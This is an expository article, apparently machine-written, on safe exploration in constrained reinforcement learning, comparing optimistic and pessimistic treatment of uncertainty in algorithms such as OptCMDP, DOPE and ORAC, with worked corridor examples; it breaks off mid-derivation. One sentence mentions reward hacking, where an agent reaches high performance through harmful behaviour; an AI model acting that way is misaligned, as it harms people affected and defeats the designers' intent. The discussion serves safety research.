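# Optimistic exploration and pessimistic safety constraints when the model is uncertain

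## Why exploration and safety disagree about the unknown

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each state, and the aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. The agent isn't given a description of how its world works, so it has to learn by trying actions. Safe exploration is the study of how it can keep doing this when some actions cause damage.

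Many agents learn a world model, which predicts the next state, and usually the reward, from the current state and action. *How Hard is it to Confuse a World Model?* (2025) describes it as an approximation of the environment's dynamics learned from observed data. In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022) describe a repeating cycle in which the agent gathers transitions, fits a model to them, plans with the model, and uses the new policy to gather more. This approach is attractive for safety because the agent can make most of its dangerous mistakes in simulation.

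Every model has regions where its data are thin and its predictions are less reliable. Exploration researchers give the agent a bonus for visiting these regions because it has something to learn there, while safety researchers penalize it for visiting them because what it hasn't yet learned could be dangerous.

### A reward to maximise and a budget to keep

The usual way to write safety into the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. A Markov decision process is the loop of states, actions and rewards above, plus the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a second signal, the cost, which marks harmful or unwanted events, and a budget for it. Write R(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect in one episode (one run from start to finish), and C(π) for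 the total cost it can expect. The task is then:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is the budget. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, give the examples of a wireless transmitter whose average radiated power must stay low and a self-driving car that must not brake or accelerate too often. Designers often set the cost to 1 in every harmful state and 0 everywhere else. As and colleagues point out that the constraint then acts as a bound on the probability of harm. If the expected number of harmful steps per episode is at most 0.01, then at most one episode in a hundred, on average, contains any harm at all.

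Because the constraint applies to expected cost, an agent can satisfy it while sometimes taking a route that exceeds the budget. Suppose a risky route has a cost of 1.2, a safe one has a cost of zero and the budget is 0.6. An agent that chooses between them by coin toss has an expected cost of 0.6, which meets the budget, and it may well earn more reward than one that always takes the safe route. Bura and colleagues note that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that does not.

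*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) argues that keeping the cost as a separate signal, instead of subtracting it from the reward, stops an agent from achieving high performance through harmful behaviour, a failure that the AI safety literature calls reward hacking.

An agent that does not know the dynamics of its environment does not know which policies are safe, because safety depends on those dynamics. Researchers score such a learner on its regret, the reward it lost during learning compared with the best safe policy, and on its constraint regret, the total amount by which it exceeded the budget. According to Wendl and colleagues, the crux of safe exploration is that a learner may do its task badly for a while but must stay within the budget in every episode, including the early ones when it knows least.

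### Turning ignorance into a number

An agent can be uncertain about what happens next for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world itself. A robot that has crossed the same icy patch a thousand times may know that it slips one time in five, but it still cannot predict whether it will slip on the next crossing, and more crossings will not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. A robot that has never crossed the floor next door is uncertain in this way, and a few crossings would resolve the uncertainty. The exploration bonus and the safety penalty should both track epistemic uncertainty. A bonus for aleatoric uncertainty would keep the agent on the ice forever, because it would keep rewarding crossings that teach the agent nothing.

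To use epistemic uncertainty an algorithm needs it as a number, and the cleanest recipe is counting. Bura and colleagues work in a small world, where one can list every state and action. Their algorithm keeps a tally n of how often the agent has taken a given action in a given state (at a given step of the episode), and it estimates the cost of that action by averaging what the agent saw. Around the average it puts an interval whose half-width is

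w = √(L/n), with L = 2·log(6SAHK/δ).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps per episode, K is the number of episodes, and δ is the risk of a wrong interval that the designer will accept. The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from the true mean.

One test problem from Bura and colleagues has 3 states, 2 actions and 6 steps per episode. With 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, L is about 30.6. After 25 visits the half-width is above 1, so the interval rules out no cost between 0 and 1. The half-width falls to 0.55 after 100 visits and 0.28 after 400, so halving the interval takes four times the data.

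The algorithm builds similar intervals for the transition probabilities, but their half-width also grows with the variance of the outcome, because the probabilities of a random outcome take more samples to estimate than those of a certain one. Aleatoric noise therefore slows learning, but the interval still shrinks to zero as n grows. The confidence set contains every model that fits inside all the intervals, and with high probability it includes the true model.

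Counting breaks down when the agent sees the world through a camera, because no two images are ever quite the same and every tally stays at zero or one. Wendl and colleagues use an ensemble instead. They train several neural networks on the same data and compare the predictions. Where data are plentiful the networks agree, since the data leave them little room to differ. Where data are thin each network fills the gap in its own way. The average prediction μ serves as the best guess and the standard deviation σ across the networks as the epistemic uncertainty, and the confidence set contains every model f with

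|f(s,a) − μ(s,a)| ≤ β·σ(s,a)

for every state s and action a. The number β is the confidence multiplier. Their theory also intersects the sets from all episodes so far, so a model that the data have ruled out once stays out.

Other methods produce the same kind of σ. Because keeping many copies of a large world model takes too much memory, As and colleagues draw several versions of one network's weights from an approximate probability distribution. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of unknown smooth functions, gives σ by an exact formula. Neural networks have no such formula, and the safety theorem of Wendl and colleagues has to assume that the true dynamics lie inside the set. A later section discusses whether that assumption is justified for ensembles.

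### Optimism, whose mistakes get corrected

For an agent with no safety constraints, the naive plan is to pick whichever action looks best on average. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) explain in *Reinforcement Learning* that if the best action happens to give low rewards the first few times, the agent drops it for a worse one and never collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is the standard remedy for too little exploration. The agent plans with the most favourable model in its confidence set, so it assumes that an option it has barely tried is as good as the data plausibly allow. Either the option is that good and the agent loses nothing by choosing it, or the visit produces data that lower the estimate and narrow the confidence interval, and the agent moves on to other options.

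One can even count the wasted visits. Suppose the half-width is 1/√n and some option is truly worse than the best one by 0.2. The average for that option can sit at most one half-width above the truth, and optimism adds one more, so its optimistic value is at most 2/√n too high. The best option's optimistic value never falls below its true value. After 100 tries 2/√n has dropped to 0.2, and from then on the worse option cannot win. (All this assumes that the intervals hold, which they do with high probability.)

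Searching through a whole set of models for the most favourable one is expensive, and for large problems hopeless. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, get round this with an exploration bonus. Their agent plans in the average model μ and pretends that the reward at each step is

r + λσ

with σ the epistemic uncertainty at that state and action. At λ = 0 this is the naive plan again, and as λ grows without limit the agent forgets its task and simply explores. They prove that for a suitable λ, and for dynamics that are smooth in a certain technical sense, the total with the bonus is at least as high as the true return of every policy, with high probability. From that they derive a regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. On a real remote-controlled car the method learned a difficult parking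 manoeuvre in 20 trials.

In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a set of networks learns to imitate fixed random functions, and the exploration bonus is the largest imitation error at a state and action. This bonus is large where the agent has little experience.

### Pessimism, whose mistakes do not

Pessimism is the mirror image: plan with the least favourable model in the confidence set. It has a very good home, which is learning from a fixed dataset with no chance to collect more. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, stress that in this offline setting no new data will ever correct a mistake in the model. Their agent also plans in a learned model, with the reward

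r − λu

where u is an estimate of the model's error. If u really is an upper bound on that error, the penalised return is a lower bound on the true one, so whatever the plan promises, reality delivers at least as much. In practice they estimate u by a heuristic, the predicted variance of the learned model. The approach is still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the same penalty to imagined transitions when training real robots offline.

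Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give the clearest account of why the penalty helps. Let v(x) be the true value of a choice x, e(x) the estimate, and x* the truly best choice. An agent that picks the x with the highest estimate loses at most

min over x of { [v(x*) − v(x)] + [v(x) − e(x)] } + max over x of { e(x) − v(x) }.

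When an agent picks the policy with the highest estimated value, its loss has two parts, one from underrating good policies and one from overrating the policy it picks. The first is small if there is at least one decent policy that the estimate does not badly underrate. The second is small only if the estimate overrates no policy by much. The agent can therefore underrate a thousand mediocre policies and lose nothing, but if it overrates a single bad policy enough, it will choose that policy and perform badly. When there are far more policies than data points, there will nearly always be such a policy. Pessimism accepts more underrating, which does less harm, in exchange for less overrating.

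Underrating an option does little harm when the dataset is fixed, because the agent would learn nothing more by choosing it. When the agent collects its own data, however, it never tries an option that it wrongly judges dangerous. The count n for that option never grows, the interval stays wide, and the agent never corrects its mistake. An optimistic agent, by contrast, tries the options it overrates and so collects the data that correct its estimates.

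Optimistic and pessimistic agents can have nearly the same formal design but treat the unknown in opposite ways. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that takes the most probable world models until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, and maximises the worst-case reward among them. They adapted it from an earlier optimistic agent by changing a maximum into a minimum and selecting the set of models differently. They write that optimism encourages exploration and pessimism discourages novelty. Their agent would never see anything new on its own, so they add a mentor who sometimes acts on its behalf.

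The effect appears even on small grid maps, where Moldovan and Abbeel tested a cautious explorer in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). In one case, the explorer rates a safe move to the south-east as unsafe based on the information it has. In another, at the strictest safety setting, it does not go east even though the exploration bonuses there are much higher.

### Three options and a budget of 0.6

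A small example shows how optimistic and pessimistic choices differ. In each episode, a robot can take corridor A, which is familiar, take corridor B, which is nearly unexplored, or go a few steps into B and come back. The confidence multiplier is 1, so the number after each "±" below is the half-width of the confidence interval. The cost budget is 0.6, and each option must meet it by itself, so the robot can't randomize between options to meet it on average.

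| Option | Reward | Cost | Best-case reward | Best-case cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor A | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Corridor B | 0.8 ± 0.6 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Entrance of B | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 0.25 ± 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Planning on averages is quickly done. All three average costs are below 0.6, A has the highest average reward, and the robot takes A.

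If the robot is optimistic about both reward and cost, it enters B. The best-case reward there is 1.4, and the best-case cost is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which clips to 0 because a cost cannot be negative. If B's true reward is 1.2 and its true cost is 0.3, the robot has found a better corridor. If B's true cost is 0.7, every trip exceeds the budget by 0.1, and as long as the reward still looks good, the robot keeps returning until even the best-case cost is above 0.6. With an average near 0.7, the half-width has to fall from 0.5 to below 0.1, which by the square-root rule takes 25 times as much data as the robot had at the start. Optimism does correct its mistakes about cost, but this can be slow, and the robot keeps violating the budget in the meantime.

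Combining optimism about reward with pessimism about cost gives a third answer. The worst-case cost of B is 0.8, which exceeds the limit of 0.6, so the robot rules B out. A and the entrance both pass, at 0.25 and 0.45, and the robot picks A because its best-case reward is 1.1, against 0.4 for the entrance. Each trip through A narrows the intervals for A but gives no information about B, so B's worst-case cost stays at 0.8 and the robot never tries it. The robot never switches to the entrance either, since even A's worst-case reward is 0.9. If B's true reward is 1.2 and its true cost is 0.3, the robot never violates the safety constraint but gives up a reward of about 0.2 in every episode.

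Without the ban on coin tosses, the robot could choose randomly between A and B, entering B in up to 64% of episodes while keeping its worst-case expected cost at 0.6. A constraint on expected cost permits this, though many people would not call it safe.

Yet the robot can visit the entrance to B safely, even in the worst case. Suppose that the floor there resembles the rest of the corridor, so that visits to the entrance also narrow the intervals for B. If the average cost stays at 0.3, B then meets the budget once the half-width of its interval drops from 0.5 to 0.3, which takes only about 2.8 times the initial data. But the robot has no incentive to collect that data, because the entrance offers little reward.

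### Why one score cannot hold both motives

An engineer who wants the robot both curious and careful might try to put both motives into one number. Take the average reward r, add a bonus of b times σ for curiosity, subtract a penalty of p times σ for caution, and choose the option with the highest score:

r + bσ − pσ = r + (b − p)σ

The right-hand side depends only on b − p, so the engineer's two parameters act as one, ranging from pessimism when b < p to optimism when b > p. A bonus of 5 with a penalty of 4 produces the same behavior as a bonus of 1 with no penalty. When b = p, the bonus and penalty cancel, and the robot plans naively, using only averages.

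In the corridor example, with the reward half-widths as σ, corridor A scores 1.0 + 0.1(b − p) and corridor B scores 0.8 + 0.6(b − p). The robot switches from A to B when b − p exceeds 0.4, regardless of B's cost. The entrance is the only option that is both safe and informative, but it scores 0.3 + 0.1(b − p), which is always 0.7 below A, so no choice of b and p can select it. Subtracting the average cost as well doesn't help, because A also has a lower average cost than the entrance.

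The bonus and penalty cancel exactly only when they use the same σ, as they do when both come from one ensemble's disagreement about the next state. Using separate widths for reward and cost helps only a little. If b multiplies the reward half-width and p the cost half-width, B beats A whenever b exceeds 0.4 + 0.9p, so a large enough bonus can overcome any penalty the engineer sets. The entrance still loses to A for all positive b and p.

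Later methods therefore treat reward and cost separately. They add the bonus to the objective, which ranks the options, and the penalty to the constraint, which determines which options are allowed. Bura and colleagues add the interval widths to the estimated cost before comparing it with the budget. They also add a bonus for little-tried actions to the objective because, they say, the penalty alone may prevent the exploration that the agent needs. Wendl and colleagues use the same σ for both the bonus and the penalty. As and colleagues use sampled models, judging a policy's reward by the most favourable sample and its cost by the least favourable.

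Separating the safety test from the exploration bonus changes what the robot does in the corridors. Suppose the worst-case cost must still pass a hard test against 0.6, and the robot gets a bonus of b times the cost half-width for what it might learn about safety. B fails the test however large b is. The entrance passes and scores 0.3 + 0.2b, against 1.0 + 0.05b for A, so the robot starts visiting the entrance once b is above roughly 4.7.

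Researchers take four positions on how pessimistic the constraint should be and what should draw the agent towards places like the entrance. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020), are optimistic about cost as well as reward, which keeps the best policy available, and they count the violations that result. Bura and colleagues, like As and colleagues, pair optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. Wachi and Sui, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), first expand the region they can show to be safe, gathering data inside it until it stops growing, and only then pursue reward. Wendl and colleagues let the agent explore until the cost so far plus the worst-case cost of carrying on would reach the budget, when a trusted fallback policy takes over.

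## Be optimistic about both reward and cost, and count the violations

An agent that may exceed its budget for a while never has to give up on an unfamiliar option. In the corridor example, if B is the better corridor, the cautious robot loses about 0.2 per episode, or 2,000 over ten thousand episodes. If B's true cost is 0.7, the optimistic robot exceeds the budget only for a while. Suppose the half-width of B's cost interval after n trips is 1/√n, so the starting value of 0.5 corresponds to four trips. The robot then gives up on B at about the hundredth trip, counting those four, so it exceeds the budget on 96 trips. The total excess is just under 10, however long the robot runs.

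Too much caution can therefore lose reward in every episode, while the total loss from too much optimism levels off. This argument is most persuasive when harms are small, recoverable and add up, as when a transmitter runs a little over its average power or a heating system lets a room get too warm. People can put a price on such harms, so the total excess is a sensible measure of them. It is a poor measure of irreversible harms, which a later section discusses.

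This approach also needs very few assumptions. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent can't explore an unknown CMDP without violations unless further assumptions are made, because it can't know that an action is unsafe without trying it. Methods that guarantee safety in every episode usually rely on a baseline policy. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta assume only that some safe policy exists, and the agent need not know it.

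### How OptCMDP plans

Their main algorithm, OptCMDP, starts each episode by updating its tallies and averages and putting an interval around each estimate, as in the counting recipe described earlier. It replaces every estimated reward with the top of its interval and every estimated cost with the bottom. (They write the task as minimising one cost under limits on others, which is the same problem with the sign of the reward reversed.) Transition probabilities have no obviously favourable end, because the value of landing in a state depends on what the policy does next. OptCMDP therefore searches over policies and transition models together:

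maximise R̃(π, p̃) subject to C̃(π, p̃) ≤ d, over all policies π and all models p̃ inside the intervals

The tildes mark totals that use the optimistic rewards and costs. The agent runs the chosen policy for one episode, adds the new data and plans again.

A change of variables turns this search into a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve reliably. Let z(s,a,s′) be the probability, at a given step, that the agent is in state s, takes action a and lands in s′. Expected reward and expected cost are then weighted sums of the z values, and the intervals around the transition probabilities become linear inequalities. Dividing the z values by the appropriate sums recovers the policy and the model.

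The argument for OptCMDP rests on one lemma: as long as the true model lies in the confidence set, the best safe policy π* passes the budget test in every episode. To see why, take any policy that is safe in the real world. The true transition model is among those that OptCMDP may choose. Under that model the policy visits the same states as in reality, and the optimistic cost at each of them is no higher than the true cost. Its optimistic total is therefore at most its true total, which is at most d. Every truly safe policy passes, π* included (along with some unsafe ones). Since π* is always a candidate and the rewards are optimistic, the policy πₖ that OptCMDP picks in episode k promises at least as much reward as π* really earns. Two inequalities follow:

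R(π*) − R(πₖ) ≤ R̃(πₖ) − R(πₖ)

C(πₖ) − d ≤ C(πₖ) − C̃(πₖ)

The left side contains the reward the agent loses and the amount by which it exceeds the budget in episode k. The right side contains only the optimistic model's error about the policy the agent is about to run. Running that policy produces data on exactly the states where the error arises. The error is roughly a sum of interval widths, each of which shrinks like 1/√n, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K is less than 2√K.

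From this, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, reward regret and constraint regret both grow at most in proportion to √K, up to logarithmic factors. If the agent runs four times as many episodes, the bound on the total excess roughly doubles and the bound on the average excess roughly halves.

But the theorem's bound is weak for the early episodes. For the three-state test problem from Bura and colleagues, the bound without its logarithms and hidden constants is about 5,100 after 1,000 episodes, while an agent that incurred the maximum cost at every step would total only 6,000. A later section reports the violations that Bura and colleagues measured when they ran OptCMDP.

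The linear program also becomes large quickly. It has about S²AH unknowns, or 2 million for a world with 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps. A second algorithm, OptCMDP-bonus, drops the search over models and plans in the average model. It adds a bonus b to each estimated reward and subtracts the same b from each estimated cost:

b = w + H · Σ w_p(s′), summed over next states s′

Here w is the half-width for rewards and costs, and w_p(s′) is the half-width for the probability of landing in s′. The factor H appears because mispredicting the next state can affect the rest of the episode, which is worth at most H. The number of unknowns falls to about SAH, or 20,000 in the same world.

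The bound for OptCMDP-bonus has the same √K term, but the term that does not depend on K is much larger. In the three-state problem it is about 490,000, compared with 1,700 for OptCMDP, again ignoring hidden constants. The bonuses can add up and push the estimated total cost far below zero, even though real costs cannot be negative. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta found no simple way to prevent this inside a linear program.

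### Overspending in one episode and saving in the next

For large problems even the smaller linear program is too slow, and most practical algorithms penalise cost instead. The agent maximises R(π) − λC(π), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier that the algorithm raises when the estimated cost exceeds the budget and lowers when it is below the budget. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* includes two optimistic algorithms of this kind, again with √K bounds, but these bounds cover only the net sum of the violations, in which an episode under the budget offsets one over it.

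Suppose the budget is 0.6 and the agent alternates between a policy with a cost of 1.2 and one with a cost of 0. After 1,000 episodes the net excess is zero, although the agent exceeded the budget 500 times, by a total of 300. Müller and colleagues object that a vehicle that has crashed into a wall gains nothing by driving too carefully in the next episode. They trace the problem to the way the algorithms adjust the penalty on cost. The penalty overshoots and the policy becomes too cautious, then the penalty drops and the policy becomes unsafe again, so the average settles while the individual policies keep oscillating.

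The objection applies to the net-sum bounds but not to OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus, whose bounds count only the excesses. It is also a little weaker than it looks, because the coin-tossing agent from the previous section, which mixes the same two costs, has no constraint regret yet takes the risky route about as often as the agent that alternates. Counting only the excesses does rule out a long run of unsafe episodes that the agent offsets with safer ones later, which coin-tossing can't produce.

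Müller and colleagues damp the swings by adding two terms to the objective, one that favours more random policies and one that discourages large Lagrange multipliers. They prove that reward regret and constraint regret grow no faster than about K^0.93, without letting good episodes offset bad ones. The share of episodes that exceed the budget by some fixed amount therefore goes to zero, but the bound shrinks extremely slowly. Cutting it tenfold takes about 10^14 times as many episodes, compared with 100 times as many for a √K bound. In simulations on random CMDPs with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, the undamped algorithm kept violating the constraint while the damped one settled on a safe policy. They tuned the settings by hand because the benefit takes many episodes to appear with the values from their theorem.

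Other researchers have since closed most of the gap. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) reached √K without offsetting, but its method takes a lot of computation. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni, 2024) achieves the same rate with an efficient algorithm.

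Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, go further and keep the total excess nearly constant as the number of episodes grows. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, uses optimistic estimates of reward and cost but tightens the budget by a safety margin that shrinks like t^(−1/6) in episode t. They choose this rate so that the margin eventually covers the remaining error in each episode, since a surplus in one episode can't make up for a shortfall in another. The margin reduces the reward in each episode, and these losses add up to a reward regret of order T^(5/6) over T episodes, well above √T.

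The near-constant total may still be very large. The proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode up to a threshold that grows at least as fast as H⁹, which is about 2 million with 5 steps per episode. In experiments with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, FlexDOME kept violations near zero while two rival algorithms kept oscillating. But Zuo and colleagues scaled the margin down by a factor of 100,000 in these runs, so the experiments do not test the margin the theorem requires.

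Researchers still count violations both with and without offsetting. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the net sum. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) also bounds it, and adds a version whose dual update accumulates only positive violations, so episodes under the limit don't offset those over it. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) reports only totals without offsetting. Its method had clearly lower violations than two baselines on simulated quadrotor and building-control tasks, over 10 runs each.

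### When the agent must also learn the budget

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta's bounds all assume that the agent knows its budget. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, consider agents that don't, such as a self-driving car on roads with unfamiliar rules. Each time their agent acts, it sees a noisy sample of the budget. It averages recent samples and puts an interval around the average. Their algorithm, SPOT, can plan with either the strictest or the loosest budget in the interval. They prove that reward regret and constraint regret are of order √T over T episodes in both cases, but both regrets are net sums, so the cancellation objection applies.

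Zuo and He describe a trade-off in which strict limits reduce violations and loose ones reduce reward regret. Their bounds make loose limits look better than that trade-off implies. If the other constants are equal, one term in the reward bound is √(SA/γ) times larger under strict limits, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and γ is the share of past episodes that the agent averages over. With 20 states, 5 actions and the full history, that factor is 10. With a single constraint, the two violation bounds have the same largest threshold term, and the bound for loose limits adds only a smaller one. These are upper bounds, so actual losses could compare differently. SPOT can also use a weighted blend of the two limits. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) also gives separate reward bounds for a loosened budget and a tightened one.

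### Optimism for agents that fear rare disasters

These algorithms count visits, which works only in small environments. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses neural networks and a stricter constraint, which limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of episodes. An agent trained under this constraint avoids rare disasters, but it may explore too little to find a good safe policy.

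Their algorithm, ORAC, keeps a separate policy for collecting data. At each step this policy shifts the agent's action, within a fixed limit, towards a higher value of

(upper bound on reward) − λ · (lower bound on tail cost)

ORAC computes both bounds from disagreement between networks, so its optimism applies to epistemic uncertainty, meaning what it hasn't yet learned. Each cost network predicts the whole range of possible costs, so ORAC remains cautious about aleatoric risk, such as the chance of a rare disaster.

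McCarthy and colleagues ran ORAC 10 times, and did the same with WCSAC, the risk-averse method that it extends, and SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains only the average cost. In a small maze with a cost budget of 5, the short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is there, and the long path always costs 4. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which is within the budget, so SAC-Lagrangian always took it. WCSAC found the long path in 60% of runs and ORAC in all of them. With a 10% chance of a guard, these rates fell to 30% and 80%. The maze also had a small extra reward that drew agents towards the long path, so optimism was not the only reason they found it.

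The other tasks were two navigation problems, in which a simulated robot must avoid obstacles, and CityLearn, in which the agent manages a building's energy through power cuts. The tail cost in this table is the average cost over the worst half of episodes for the navigation tasks and the worst 5% for CityLearn.

| Task and budget | Method | Reward | Mean cost | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |
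| | WCSAC | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| | ORAC | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| PointButton1, 10 | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| | WCSAC | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| | ORAC | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| CityLearn, 720 | SAC-Lagrangian | −605.9 | 772.6 | 861.2 |
| | WCSAC | −1417.6 | 623.3 | 699.7 |
| | ORAC | −1299.3 | 629.6 | 702.8 |

ORAC's gains here are much smaller than in the maze. In CityLearn it earned about 8% more reward than WCSAC and stayed within the budget. In PointButton1 it met the budget and WCSAC didn't. But when the constraint covered the worst quarter of episodes, both exceeded the budget of 10, with ORAC at 12.7 and WCSAC at 11.4. Most of the differences in the navigation tasks are smaller than the spread between runs.

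McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC aims for a policy that is safe once training ends, but that it does not guarantee safe exploration. The costs in the table come from 100 test episodes per run after training, so they do not show how far ORAC exceeded the budget while exploring.

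## Be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost

OptCMDP never rules out a truly safe policy, but as a result its total excess over the budget grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove that, with high probability, an agent can keep its reward regret at that order without ever exceeding the budget. The agent must start with a baseline policy whose expected cost d_b it knows to be strictly below the budget d. A later section discusses where such a policy could come from.

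Their approach is the one that sent the corridor robot into A. It is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, so it raises both estimates. Researchers first used the idea for bandits, problems where the agent makes a single choice per episode, as the corridor robot does. The approach is harder to use in longer episodes, because a mistake about where an action leads also causes errors in the predicted cost of everything that follows.

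### Raising both estimates

The first algorithm from Liu and colleagues, OptPess-LP, keeps the same tallies and averages as the counting recipe and uses a single half-width for everything, w = √(Z/n), with Z = log(16S²AHK/δ). In each episode it plans in the average model with these two estimates:

raised cost = ĉ + (1 + HS)·w

raised reward = r̂ + (1 + HS)·(1 + 4H/(d − d_b))·w

The hats mark averages. The agent uses a linear program to find the policy with the highest raised total reward among those whose raised total cost is at most d, then runs that policy.

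The safety proof depends on the factor 1 + HS. One w covers the possible error in the cost itself, and the remaining HS·w covers errors about the next state. Each of the S landing probabilities may be off by w, so their total error may be as large as S·w, and landing in the wrong state changes the cost of the rest of the episode by at most H. At every step, the agent therefore adds at least as much cost as these errors could have left out. As long as the intervals hold, the raised total can't fall below the true total, so a policy that passes the test is safe in reality.

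At first no policy passes, not even the baseline, because the raise in cost is very large. The agent runs the baseline and collects data until the baseline's raised cost drops below the midpoint between d_b and d. Using the midpoint instead of d leaves room for policies close to the baseline to pass as well, so the agent can begin to move away from it.

### Choosing the model too

Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP and found it so pessimistic that the agent fell back on the baseline for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE (for doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), uses narrower intervals and a second kind of optimism. Let w now be the half-width from the counting recipe, and let W be the sum, over all next states, of the half-widths for the landing probabilities. DOPE plans with

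penalised cost = ĉ + w + H·W

raised reward = r̂ + [3H/(d − d_b)]·w + [H²/(d − d_b)]·W

(The paper minimises its objective, so the bonus appears there with a minus sign.) Like OptCMDP, DOPE then searches jointly over policies and all transition models in the confidence set, but it uses these two estimates instead of OptCMDP's.

This looks reckless, since the agent tests its policy for safety in a model that it picked for being favourable. The penalty covers exactly this. Compare the true model with any other model in the confidence set. Each landing probability lies within one half-width of the average in both, so the two models can differ by up to 2W in total at a given state and action. But whatever probability one model takes away from some states it has to give to others, so at most W changes place. Each unit that does changes the cost of the rest of the episode by at most H. The error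 per step is therefore at most H·W, which is what the penalty adds. (The published proof puts the total difference at W, which overlooks a factor of two, but the cancellation restores the result.)

A policy's penalised cost in any plausible model is an upper bound on its true cost. OptPess-LP accepts a policy only if the bound from the average model is within the budget. DOPE accepts a policy if the bound from at least one plausible model is within the budget, so it can choose from more policies, all of which are still safe.

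In one test problem, a device streams media from a wireless base station and stores up to 20 packets in a buffer, which gives 21 states. At each of 10 steps it chooses fast or slow service. It should avoid an empty buffer while using the fast service at most 5 times per episode on average, and the baseline uses it once on average, so H = 10, d = 5 and d_b = 1. For this problem, DOPE's penalty weights w by 1 and W by 10, while its bonus weights them by 7.5 and 25.

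Suppose the agent plans for ten million episodes with δ = 0.05 and has already tried some action a million times. OptPess-LP still adds 1.17 to the cost of that action, although no step can cost more than 1. DOPE adds at most 0.18. The difference comes mostly from the landing probabilities. The buffer can only grow by one packet, shrink by one or stay the same, but OptPess-LP adds a full half-width for each of the 21 states. DOPE's half-widths depend on the variance of the outcome, so states where the agent never lands add very little. If every step had a million visits, OptPess-LP would raise the baseline's cost to about 12.7, above the threshold of 3, so the agent would still be running the baseline. DOPE would raise it to at most about 2.8, which is within the budget of 5.

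### Why the bonus has to outweigh the penalty

The regret proof for OptCMDP relied on the best safe policy π* passing the budget test in every episode. With a pessimistic test, the penalised cost of π* will usually exceed the budget early on, so the agent is not allowed to run it.

The agent may still follow π* part of the time. Suppose that in the streaming problem the agent knows the baseline's cost is exactly 1. The true cost of π* is 5, but its penalised cost is 9 because the agent knows little about the states that π* visits. A policy that follows π* half the time and the baseline otherwise has a penalised cost of (1 + 9)/2 = 5, which is just within the limit. The linear program includes such mixtures because, for each one, some ordinary randomised policy visits every state-action pair as often as the mixture does.

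But the mixture may earn much less reward than π*. The reward in an episode is at most 10, so following π* only half the time can lose up to 5. For the agent to stay optimistic, the bonus has to make up for that loss. The agent overestimates the cost of π* by 4, which also measures its uncertainty about π*. Suppose the bonus adds b per unit of uncertainty. The agent follows π* half the time and gets a bonus of 4b when it does, so it needs ½ · 4b = 5, or b = 2.5.

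In general, let x be the overestimate. The largest share of π* that passes is

α = (d − d_b)/(d − d_b + x)

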